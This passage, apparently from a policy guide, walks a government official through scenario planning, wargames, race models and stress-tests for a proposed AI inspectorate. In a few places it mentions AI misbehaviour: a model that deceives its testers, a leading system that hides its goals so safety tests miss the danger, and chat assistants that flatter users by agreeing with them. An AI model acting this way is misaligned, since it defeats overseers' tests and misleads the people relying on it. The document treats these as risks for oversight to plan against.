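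*Effects of scenarios on decisionmaking quality in early design* also found a small benefit from using scenarios in product design. Engineers from a manufacturing company and university students weighed the environmental benefits of a new technology against its cost, some with scenarios and some without. The scenarios improved six of seven good decision-making practices, as measured by a standard questionnaire.

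### When scenarios made forecasts worse

In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for six phones and tablets, then asked for a forecast of next week's demand, a confidence rating and a production order. The researchers had invented the figures so that demand varied at random around a constant average of 125 units. The best forecast was therefore always 125, and they could check the students' forecasts against it. They randomly assigned the students to receive the graphs alone or with a best-case and a worst-case scenario, written in mild or strong language.

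| Who made the forecasts | Average error, in units |
|---|---|
| Students with no scenarios | 16.9 |
| Students with mildly worded scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with strongly worded scenarios | 23.4 |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |

The students with scenarios also placed worse production orders, mainly because their forecasts were worse. The scenarios did not eliminate overconfidence either, since nearly every student in all three groups underestimated how much demand varied.

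Goodwin and colleagues think that students noticed the scenario that matched the latest week's demand and ignored the other one. The good news about the product seemed to explain a recent rise above average, and the bad news seemed to explain a fall. For the steadier products, each extra unit of demand in the latest week raised the forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and by about 1.5 with them, even though these movements in demand were random.

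The random-demand scenarios contained nothing that could have improved the forecasts. AI capabilities, by contrast, have a real upward trend, and a good scenario can tell readers something they don't know. But the official's readers could easily make the same mistake. In the month after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a minister may take Take-Off seriously and skip Slow Burn, the scenario in which progress slows. After a quiet year, she might do the reverse.

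The students still found the scenarios useful for their forecasts, giving them average ratings above 4 out of 5. The official therefore can't tell from a feedback form whether her own scenarios have helped.

Showing people opposite scenarios together may also distort their judgement of each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index on the assumption that a best or worst case would come true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen the opposite case, though a second imagined future doesn't change what would happen in the first. The effect resembles the way a grey square looks darker beside a white one. The official could have her readers write down what each scenario would mean for an inspectorate before they turn to the next.

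### Three workshops with transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people who advise on long-term infrastructure decisions, rather than on students. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on their regions' freight needs over the next 30 years. The agencies invited company heads, transport managers, government planners and others with useful knowledge. Most of the participants' advice concerned real projects, such as roads, railway lines and ports.

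Each workshop had the same design:

1. A few days beforehand, the experts said which investments they would recommend and how confident they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping a similar mix of professions in each group, and sent out a description to read.
3. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario. Every expert divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that future and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The experts then answered the first questionnaire again.
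4. In the afternoon, the groups met, watched videos of all the scenarios and compared their votes, looking for investments that were useful in most futures. They then answered the questionnaire a third time.

Many individual judgements changed after experts used the scenarios, even though average confidence barely did. In the second workshop, at an ocean port, 69.5% of the 285 judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence. Average confidence was 0.811 before the scenarios and 0.814 after all of them, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Increases and decreases in individual confidence can cancel out in the average. In the first workshop, at a state transport department, 55.1% of 343 judgements changed, while the share of "highly certain" answers stayed at 46%. Support for the investments fell from 80% of the answers to 73%.

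After experts used a single scenario, their judgements tended to change in the direction that scenario supported. Of all the changed judgements at the port, 47.2% became more favourable to the investment and 52.8% became less favourable. The favourable share rose to 62.9% for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario, and the unfavourable share rose to 68.6% for those the group had found wasteful. If the official gives a minister only Take-Off, she should expect the minister to move towards policies that would work in that scenario.

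The 69.5% is hard to interpret because there was no control group, as the agencies wanted every expert's advice for their planning. People who answer the same question twice in a week don't always give the same answer, especially on a seven-point scale, and a day of discussion without scenarios might also have changed the experts' minds. Random inconsistency doesn't explain as well why the changes followed the scenario. But the experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted as useful, so those who had come to like a project may also have voted for it.

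Experts who began with complete certainty changed their judgements less often. At the port, they changed 36.5% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71.3% for all participants. Some may have already expected what the scenario described and so had no reason to change, while others may have dismissed the scenario because they didn't believe it.

A case at NASA's Johnson Space Center shows how such resistance can work. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises an account co-written by an employee with more than thirty years at the center. In 2005, the center's director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. One had the center bringing together commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight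 was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with more familiar ones. Working with partners later gained support, and the center formed alliances with industry. The scenarios may have prepared the leaders for this change, but the growth of commercial spaceflight could have persuaded them on its own.

### A preference for flexible options

In the third workshop, at a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose among four ways to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The least flexible option committed the agency to specific projects. The most flexible only set aside money for that kind of infrastructure.

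| Option | Before the scenarios | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

This result is the most relevant to the inspectorate. A minister who has compared several futures may prefer the official's middle course to building an inspectorate at once or doing nothing. Under that course, the law's powers take effect only when signposts appear.

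The evidence for this is only suggestive. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, and the questionnaire described how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers were interested in. The experts still chose the least flexible option half the time, perhaps because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that they wanted to start work immediately. Nobody knows whether the flexible choices were better. A law with dormant powers would be a poor choice if the first serious accident came without warning, since the government would have no inspectors ready.

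### Learning to write scenarios

The Good Judgment Project, whose short training course improved volunteers' forecasts, also tested a course on scenarios. In the first year of its forecasting contest, it randomly assigned forecasters to no training or to a course of about 45 minutes on either probability or scenarios. The scenario course taught people to think of new futures, consider the best and worst cases, and question their assumptions. It also warned them against expecting too much change or giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

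Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than untrained forecasters, and that those with probability training were more accurate still. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found no difference between the two courses, with scenario training improving Brier scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. The results probably differ because the analyses cover different people. Mellers and colleagues compared nearly 1,600 forecasters, including many who worked in teams, while Chang and colleagues compared 384 who had each attempted more than 30 questions.

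Unlike the port experts or the MBA students, these forecasters made predictions that the organisers could score against real events. The results are therefore the best evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve judgement. But the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and the scenario course also included lessons about probability, which may account for some of the gain. The forecasters invented their own scenarios, whereas a minister usually reads someone else's. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident. The official could ask readers to write half a page on a future missing from her set of scenarios.

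### Using scenarios with ministers and colleagues

A single scenario tends to shift its readers' judgement towards the future it describes, so the official should use several. She could copy the transport workshops by giving each colleague one scenario at random, then bringing everyone together to compare results. Each scenario would then have a group that has taken it seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss the least welcome one.

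She should also record judgements before and after the scenarios, since the average can stay the same even when many individual judgements change. For each possible inspectorate, her colleagues write down their recommendation, their reason, their confidence in it and a range for the cost of a serious accident. Phadnis and colleagues suggest recording reasons because someone may keep the same recommendation for a different reason. For example, a colleague who supported an inspectorate because it would reassure the public may now support it because hospitals depend on foreign models.

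A small change to the timetable would give her the control group that the transport workshops lacked. Suppose all 20 of her colleagues answer the questions on Monday and again on Friday, but only ten, chosen at random, read the scenarios in between. The rest read them the following week. If the readers change 60% of their answers and the others change 40%, the scenarios account for only about 20 percentage points. With so few people, even that difference could be due to chance, so she would need to repeat the test with other departments. She could also add a third group that reads only Take-Off, to measure how much one alarming story about AI changes people's answers.

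The minister shouldn't be told that scenarios cure overconfidence. Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker and Phadnis, write that scenarios can help compensate for it, but of the experiments that measured confidence or ranges, only Schoemaker's was favourable. It is safer to promise that she will consider futures she might have ignored, and may look harder at options she can change later.

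Most of these experiments ran for a single session, and Phadnis and colleagues did not test how long the changes last once people return to their normal work. If the minister reads the scenarios in January and will decide in June, the official should ask for her judgement again in May.

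## Anticipating how people and organisations will behave

Most steps in the story about the cancelled hospital operations depend on what people do, such as releasing a model without noticing its fault. A scenario that describes only what AI can do leaves out such steps, so readers fill them in with guesses.

Suppose that in one of the official's scenarios, AI can read medical scans as well as a good doctor by 2035. If hospitals use it for an occasional second opinion, a fault in the system does little harm. If they have stopped training radiologists, and the remaining ones approve whatever the system suggests, the same fault could harm thousands of patients. The British scenarios score adoption separately from capability for this kind of reason. The official also needs to write down who would trust the system too much, which developers would cut corners to get ahead, and whether anyone who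 found a fault would report it.

Suppose ten engineers notice a fault and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 97% if they decide independently, but could be as low as 30% if they all take their cue from the same manager. The report also has to reach the people who can act on it, which didn't happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A scenario in which a developer fixes every fault within a week is therefore optimistic about how reliably its staff will report faults and pass those reports on.

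### How deeply organisations adopt AI

The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) treats AI adoption as a continuum from shallow to deep. A clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy an email is a shallow adopter. The team describes adoption as deep when an organisation builds AI into its main processes and uses it often for complex work, including decisions. In 2025, the team thought that much adoption was still shallow. An inspectorate matters more in a country where adoption is deep, because a bank that uses AI only for emails can switch it off on the day of an accident.

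The team names motivation, capability and trust as the three things that move people along the continuum. These factors don't always depend on how good the technology is. In one experiment the team cites, some participants earned money for correct answers and could get help from a person or an AI system. They strongly preferred the person, even when the AI was more accurate. Other participants began with a sum of money and lost some for each mistake, and they showed no such preference. If this result holds outside the laboratory, a wave of fraud could speed up adoption by making people see AI as protection, even if the models don't improve.

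People may also accept AI advice more readily when a human adviser presents it, whether or not the adviser has checked it. The OECD summarises research by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, in which people were most likely to follow investment advice from a human adviser who used AI. They showed no clear preference between advice from a human alone and advice from AI alone.

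Early habits may be hard to change. The Behavioural Insights Team argued in autumn 2025 that the next 6 to 18 months would be decisive for the norms of AI use. The team sells behavioural advice, and its forecast would be hard to test because nobody has defined when a norm has become fixed. A simpler signpost for the official to watch is the share of hospitals and banks that could still do their main work for a week without AI.

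She could ask AI systems to play members of the public and predict how they would react. Government researchers in the United Arab Emirates tried this with a language model trained on demographic data. According to the OECD, the simulated citizens reflected public opinion and identified the most effective messages, but often overestimated the messages' effect. They could therefore help her choose between two ways of explaining an inspectorate, but not estimate how many people either would persuade.

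### Keeping a human in the loop

Many plans for safe AI rely on a human in the loop, a person who reviews the system's suggestions and can overrule them. These plans work only if the person notices when the system is wrong. But people tend to follow a machine's advice even when they know enough to see that it is mistaken, which is called automation bias.

Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist at University Hospital Cologne, and his colleagues published an experiment on automation bias in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each in a standard category for the likelihood of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong on purpose.

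| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced doctors did better, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment was small, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Doctors may take more care at work, where treatment does depend on them, but they may also take less, because a system that is hardly ever wrong gives them little reason to stay alert.

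In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations fell furthest short of the better one alone when making decisions, and did better when creating something. As AI improves, a human check will presumably lower average accuracy in more of its uses. Officials can therefore no longer assume that adding a person makes a system safer, although they may still want a human check if it prevents a disaster and adds only slightly more small errors.

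The way an AI system communicates may make the problem worse. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that when an AI expresses high confidence, people tend to become more confident in the decisions they make with it, even when the AI is wrong. Many chat assistants also tend to agree with their users. If a doctor tells the system she suspects that a finding on a scan is harmless, it may agree with her, and she may mistake that for an independent second opinion.

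The official can now correct her scenario. In her first draft, AI reads 100,000 scans a year and gets 2% of them wrong, and a doctor reviews each one. She assumed that doctors would catch 80% of the 2,000 errors, so 400 would reach patients. If doctors overrule wrong suggestions as rarely as those in Cologne did, between about 1,100 and 1,600 errors would reach patients. That makes the harm roughly three to four times as great, with the same technology and law.

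The share of errors that doctors miss could also grow from year to year. The Behavioural Insights Team warns that people who hand mental tasks to AI may lose skill at them. By 2040, many of the doctors reviewing scans might never have read one without AI. The official should therefore include at least one scenario in which doctors catch a smaller share of errors over time.

The correction also changes what inspectors should look for. If they ask a hospital only whether a person approves each decision, the hospital will say yes. They'd learn more by slipping a few scans with known errors into the day's work and counting how many the doctors catch. If the doctors miss most of them, the hospital could have each doctor record her own reading before she sees the system's. That would take up much of the time the AI was meant to save, so managers would be under pressure to drop the practice. The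 Behavioural Insights Team suggests building "helpful friction" into the system instead, for example by having it show the user some of the risks of a choice. Its proposals also need to be tested with planted errors before anyone relies on them.

### A simple model of a race

Developers may see a danger clearly and still take it, because they fear that a rival will get there first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this worry into a short mathematical model. They assume that the first team to build a very powerful AI gains an enormous advantage. The race then works as follows:

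1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses its precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. With an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

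The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for a skill gap of only a tenth of the possible range. If µ is 1, it can make up for any gap.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth e × s to the team, so it gains εes/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

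s = µ/(en)

and the teams settle there, or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each takes precautions of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

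| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them. A country that founded its own frontier developer to depend less on foreigners might therefore make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being careful.

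This matters for the inspectorate because inspectors produce knowledge. If it published how capable each developer's unreleased models were, it might speed up the race. Publishing only whether each developer had done its safety tests would avoid some of that risk, but the public would learn less about upcoming models.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider inspectors, but their assumptions can show what happens if a government controls only one of two developers. In the first case in the table, if inspectors force one developer to take full precautions and its rival knows this, the rival's best choice is precautions of about 0.82, because it can now win while taking more precautions. The chance of a disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. That favours inspection by one country alone, but the inspected developer now wins one race in three, down from one in two, which would give it a strong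 motive to leave the country or hide what it was doing.

These percentages apply only to the model. Nobody can measure enmity or µ for real companies. In the model, the race has a single finish line, customers and courts play no part, and no small accident warns the teams before the large one. The useful results are the directions of the effects, and the official can question the assumptions behind them one at a time.

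### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, several developers paused some of their work or called for a slower pace. This seems to contradict the model, in which teams cut their precautions until no team would gain from cutting further.

Calls to slow down are easy to explain, because racing developers can all be better off if they all do. In the two-team case with an enmity of 1, each team can expect a result worth 0.25 if they race and 0.5 if both take full precautions. If one then cheats, it gets about 0.54. A developer can therefore sincerely want a slower race and still be tempted to break an agreement. Calling for a slowdown also takes very little effort, and a company that is behind may hope the call will hold back the leader.

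A pause by one company acting alone is harder to explain. The company may have a comfortable lead. In the model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a leader who is far enough ahead can stop for a while. Or the company may be responding to costs that the model leaves out. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious enough to bring a subpoena, yet small enough for everyone to survive it. A developer that has just had an accident of that size has reasons to stop even if it cares only about money. Managers may also be worried, and willing to let competitors gain on them.

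If companies pause because they have a comfortable lead, pauses will become rarer as rivals catch up. If they pause because of lawsuits and embarrassed customers, pauses will continue for as long as accidents come to light, and an inspectorate that uncovered more accidents would cause more pauses. For each pause, the official should record what work stopped and for how long, the company's stated conditions for restarting, and whether a rival released a better model in the meantime. A company that stayed paused while it lost customers would be strong evidence against the gloomier accounts of the race.

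*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper on the race between countries, adds risks that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. These risks could lead countries to cooperate to stop the technology spreading, but only if governments notice them, believe in them and believe that other governments do too. Participants in an exercise can form and change these beliefs as it goes on, whereas modellers have to assume them.

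### How a tabletop exercise works

Tabletop exercises, in which people might play the minister, the developer and the inspector, come from military wargames. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, traces modern wargames to a Prussian board game for training officers. It lists four features that distinguish a wargame from a computer simulation or a group discussion: human players, a scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players decide.

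The official could run one about her inspectorate in a day:

1. She assigns the roles, which might be the digital minister, the chief inspector, two foreign developers, a chain of hospitals and a neighbouring government. Two people share each role, so that they have to explain their reasoning to each other.
2. Each pair gets some private information. One developer knows that its new model deceived its testers. The minister knows that the hospitals have no backup system.
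3. The game proceeds in turns that each represent six months. Players negotiate in the open or in private, then hand in their decisions in writing.
4. Adjudicators work out what happens, using written rules, their own judgement and sometimes dice. A developer that skipped its tests might have an accident on a roll of one or two, and a careful developer only on a one. The adjudicators tell everyone what the newspapers would know, and tell each pair what only they would have learned.
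5. In the debrief, players step out of their roles, reveal their private information and explain their choices. The official asks when they would have acted differently in real life, and which rule did most to decide the result.

The debrief often yields the most useful material. The official might learn, for example, that the chief inspector never asked about deception because she was afraid of annoying the developer, which was not in any written scenario.

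Intelligence Rising is a game of this kind about the AI race between the United States and China. Players represent the two governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. By 2024, its facilitators had run 43 games over four years. They often saw races make the situation less stable and companies' interests clash with those of their governments. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, because a lead helps little if a rival can steal the model. An unexpected crisis could change the course of a whole game. These observations come from people who knew what the game was meant to teach. They describe what players tended to do under its rules, which is weaker evidence than a record of what governments have done.

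RAND's exercises are shorter and concentrate on a single decision. Participants simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, where the most senior American security officials prepare advice for the president. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that each scenario presents both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a future transformed by AI. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the participants work out what the crisis means and what the government should do.

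Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each run lasted two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. RAND repeated some scenarios. In two *Infinite Potential* reports, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of a scenario in which the accidental release of a virus designed with AI leads to a pandemic. Those ten runs had 119 participants, including senior officials. If nine groups out of ten ask for the same missing information, the government probably lacks it, whereas a single group might have asked because one member happened to be a virologist.

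All these players represented the American government, which can expect a response when it contacts the heads of the leading developers. A mid-sized country can use the same method but can't adopt the results. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day scenarios exercise with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports that participants came from government, universities and business, and that staff from Canada's foresight unit led two of the groups.

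### Does role-play predict decisions?

An exercise can prepare people for a crisis without predicting how it will go, but some evidence suggests that simple role-plays can also predict how people will behave. In 1999, New Zealand's government split most of its electricity generation into competing companies. Executives at one of them, Contact Energy, played the companies' managers in a series of trading simulations. The behaviour in the simulations was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored it. One of Contact's managers later said that the simulations had correctly predicted what happened, and that the company had suffered for ignoring them.

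The manager told this story to Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher who then tested the method properly. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting how real disputes ended. Some students and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, read a description of a dispute and chose the most likely decision from a list. Other students took roles in the dispute, negotiated for up to about an hour, and recorded the decision they reached. Green disguised most of the disputes so that nobody would recognise them. Across six cases, the students' unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, the game theorists' predictions 37% and the role-plays 64%.

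*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes and dropped one. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Dispute | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
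| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

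Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight disputes, which would happen by luck about once in 256 times if it were no better than the game theorists. A single role-play was wrong more than a third of the time. Green also took the most common role-play result for each dispute, which was right in seven of the eight cases, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. Game theorists with more years of experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who spent more time on the problem.

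People in a dispute react to each other's reactions, which is hard to follow in one's head. In *Role Thinking*, Green examined whether people could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in the other side's position. Naval postgraduate students did this for nine disputes and were hardly more accurate than guessing. Forecasters who started from similar past disputes did better, with 45% correct. If the official has no time to organise a role-play, she can at least look for earlier cases in which a small country demanded access to a powerful foreign company.

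Eight disputes is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and nobody can show that they represent disputes in general. In six of the eight, he or his colleagues listed the possible decisions after they knew the outcome. An official who has to write such a list in advance may leave out what actually happens. Green dropped a ninth dispute, the only one in which game theorists had beaten role-players (84% to 76%), because it involved a company's directors deciding alone, with no other side to react to. Including it does not change his conclusion, since the averages over all nine disputes are 63% for role-play and 37% for game theorists.

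It is also unclear whether the experiments tested game theory. Independent raters found little sign of it in the experts' explanations of their forecasts. Green received completed answers from only 21 of the 558 addresses on his first mailing list. A blog review, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), summarises some of the academic criticism. Gary Bolton objected that a researcher needs game theory to design a role-play. George Wright thought game theory was a poor tool for one-off disputes, and suggested that role-play works by showing people that their own experience of conflict is relevant. He asked whether older people, who have more such experience, would forecast better after a role-play. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green replied that none of the objections threatened his conclusion.

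In the most favourable commentary, *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) remarks that studies of forecasting seldom find such large improvements. His view deserves some caution because he had worked on role-play for years, and much of the data in Green's first study came from Armstrong's own experiments. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be more informative than another endorsement.

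Armstrong also finds that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. One of the official's questions fits that description. She wants to know what a foreign developer will do if her country demands access to its laboratory. She first lists the possible answers, for instance that the developer agrees, agrees with conditions, refuses and stays, or withdraws its products. Ten groups of students then act out the negotiation. If the developer agrees with conditions in seven of the groups, she can compare that forecast with her experts'. Green estimated that ten role-plays, including the description of the dispute, cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time.

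The question of whether the world will lose control of AI by 2040 doesn't fit the description. It involves too many parties, has no list of possible outcomes that anyone would trust, and doesn't end in a single decision.

### Scripts, stakes and repeated games

The main objection to AI exercises is that players follow the designer's script. If the rules say that the first developer to reach a certain level wins, players will race, and the organisers will report that developers race. If every game includes a terrible accident, players will conclude that accidents are likely. Players also face no real consequences for their decisions. A real chief executive might lose her job for halting a product, but somebody playing one can halt it without that risk, just as somebody playing a president can start a war without suffering its effects.

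The history of wargames supports part of this objection. *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020) examines declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and finds significant errors. Curry infers that today's games about future conflicts are similarly flawed. He still considers games invaluable, but warns against trusting their predictions too much.

Green's experiments partly address the concern about stakes, because his students predicted the outcomes better than people who only thought about them, even though they had nothing to gain or lose from the nurses' pay or the water of the Euphrates. But the students were acting out familiar motives, such as wanting more money or not wanting to give way. Few people have run a company whose product may be deceiving it, so role-players' instincts may be a poor guide to how such a company would behave.

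Repeating the game with varied rules can answer part of the objection about the script. Suppose the official runs her game 20 times with inspectors who publish each developer's capabilities and 20 times with inspectors who keep them secret, and assigns players to the two versions at random. Developers skip their safety tests in 14 of the public games and 6 of the secret ones. The script was otherwise the same, so it can't explain the difference. The games also test, on people, the race model's prediction that knowledge makes racing worse. She could then remove the rule that the first developer wins everything, to see whether the difference depends on it. If the difference vanishes, she has to check whether that rule holds in the real world.

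She can also test her own influence by asking a colleague who opposes the inspectorate to write a second version of the game. She can give players something to lose by paying them according to how well their side does. A small payment won't reproduce the fear of bankruptcy, but if doubling it makes players noticeably more careful, she should distrust any result from unpaid games.

Most ministries couldn't run forty games, but a team could shorten each one to a single decision, as RAND did. Even then, repeating the games can't correct a mistake that every version shares. For example, if no designer thinks of letting an engineer phone a journalist, no player will do it.

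## Testing a policy against several futures

The official now has a set of scenarios and some idea of how developers, doctors and inspectors would behave in them, but she still has to check whether an inspectorate would do any good in those scenarios. Governments have sometimes prepared at length for one future and then met another. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, so they failed against COVID-19.

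### Running a stress-test

GO-Science runs a policy stress-test as a workshop of up to two hours for up to 16 people. Each group takes one scenario, imagines it has come true, and decides whether the policy would be robust, need modifying or be redundant. The organisers then put all the verdicts in one table.

Before the workshop, the official writes down what her policy is meant to achieve and what it assumes, so that participants can tell where it fails. Her inspectorate aims to find dangerous faults in frontier AI early enough for hospitals, banks and ministries to protect themselves. She assumes that developers will admit the inspectors, that there are few enough developers to visit, that tests can reveal a dangerous model, and that there will be dangerous faults to find. If the workshop tests the policy against the British scenarios for 2030, it might produce this table.

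| Scenario | Verdict | What breaks | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Redundant | Inspectors find little, and the best ones leave | Keep a small team until there is more to do |
| Open Frontier | Modify | There are too many developers to visit | Test the systems that hospitals and banks actually use |
| Augmented Growth | Robust | Nothing important | None |
| Transformation Economy | Modify | The country depends on two developers, so it can't credibly threaten to ban them | Write access for inspectors into contracts early |
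| Take-Off | Modify | The leading system hides its goals, so tests miss the danger | Make sure hospitals can work without AI |

Two of the revisions concern domestic hospitals and banks, where inspectors don't need a foreign company's permission. The official had thought only about visiting laboratories. She adds a power to test AI systems where people use them, then checks the revised policy against the same five scenarios.

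Participants can spoil the exercise by changing the scenario to make the policy work. Someone in the Take-Off group may say, for example, that the developer would surely cooperate if the minister telephoned. GO-Science tells groups to keep to the logic of their scenario and warns facilitators that people may be defensive about options they favour. The official could therefore ask a colleague from another department to lead each group. GO-Science also calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and expects a complex policy to need several.

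### Working back from a desired future

A stress-test looks for futures in which a policy fails. In backcasting, people instead start from a future they want and work back to what they must do now. GO-Science's version takes four or five hours over two workshops. Participants describe how the desired future differs from the present and build a timeline backwards. They mark each event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control, then plan how to bring about the events they control and influence the others. The method is meant to counter present bias, the tendency to prefer quick gains to larger ones later.

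Suppose the official wants inspectors who can examine a suspect model within a week by the end of 2032.

| Date | What must have happened | Within the government's control? |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2032 | Inspectors can examine a suspect model within a week | Partly |
| End of 2031 | Two developers have let inspectors practise on real models | No |
| End of 2030 | Thirty inspectors have finished their training | Yes |
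| End of 2029 | The powers are in force and recruitment has begun | Partly |
| June 2027 | The minister has asked Parliament for the law | Yes |

In the timeline, the first useful inspection comes three years after the powers start. If the government waits for a clear warning before starting them, that warning has to come at least three years before the danger. Recruiting and training a small team as soon as the law passes could shorten the delay.

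People can also work back from more than one future. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington in July 2026. They considered a slow and a fast version of 2030 and looked for actions worth starting in 2026 in either case. In the discussions about the United States, participants generally gave priority to training workers in both futures. Those discussing the rest of the world were more likely to see training as useful mainly in the slow one. Many participants doubted that their proposals matched the disruption in the fast future. People who look for actions that suit every future can easily end up with modest ones, so the official should also ask what she would do if she knew the worst future was coming.

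### Scores and regret

A minister can't learn from "modify" how badly a policy fails or whether another would do better, so the official scores each policy in each future. To keep the arithmetic short, she uses three futures and three policies. In the futures, AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The policies are waiting, setting up a full inspectorate now, and passing an enabling law whose powers start in stages when signposts appear. The scores below are invented. They run from 0 to 10 and include both the cost of the policy and the harm it prevents.

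| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Full inspectorate now | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Enabling law with staged powers | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Waiting scores 8 if progress slows, because the country saves its money and loses little. It scores 0 in a take-off, because there is no law and nobody to enforce it. The full inspectorate is expensive and has little to do if progress slows, but it has experienced staff in a take-off. The staged law costs something in every future, and its inspectors are still learning when a take-off comes.

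A policy's regret in each future is the best score in that future minus the policy's own score. If progress slows, for example, the best score is 8 and the full inspectorate scores 3, so its regret is 5.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
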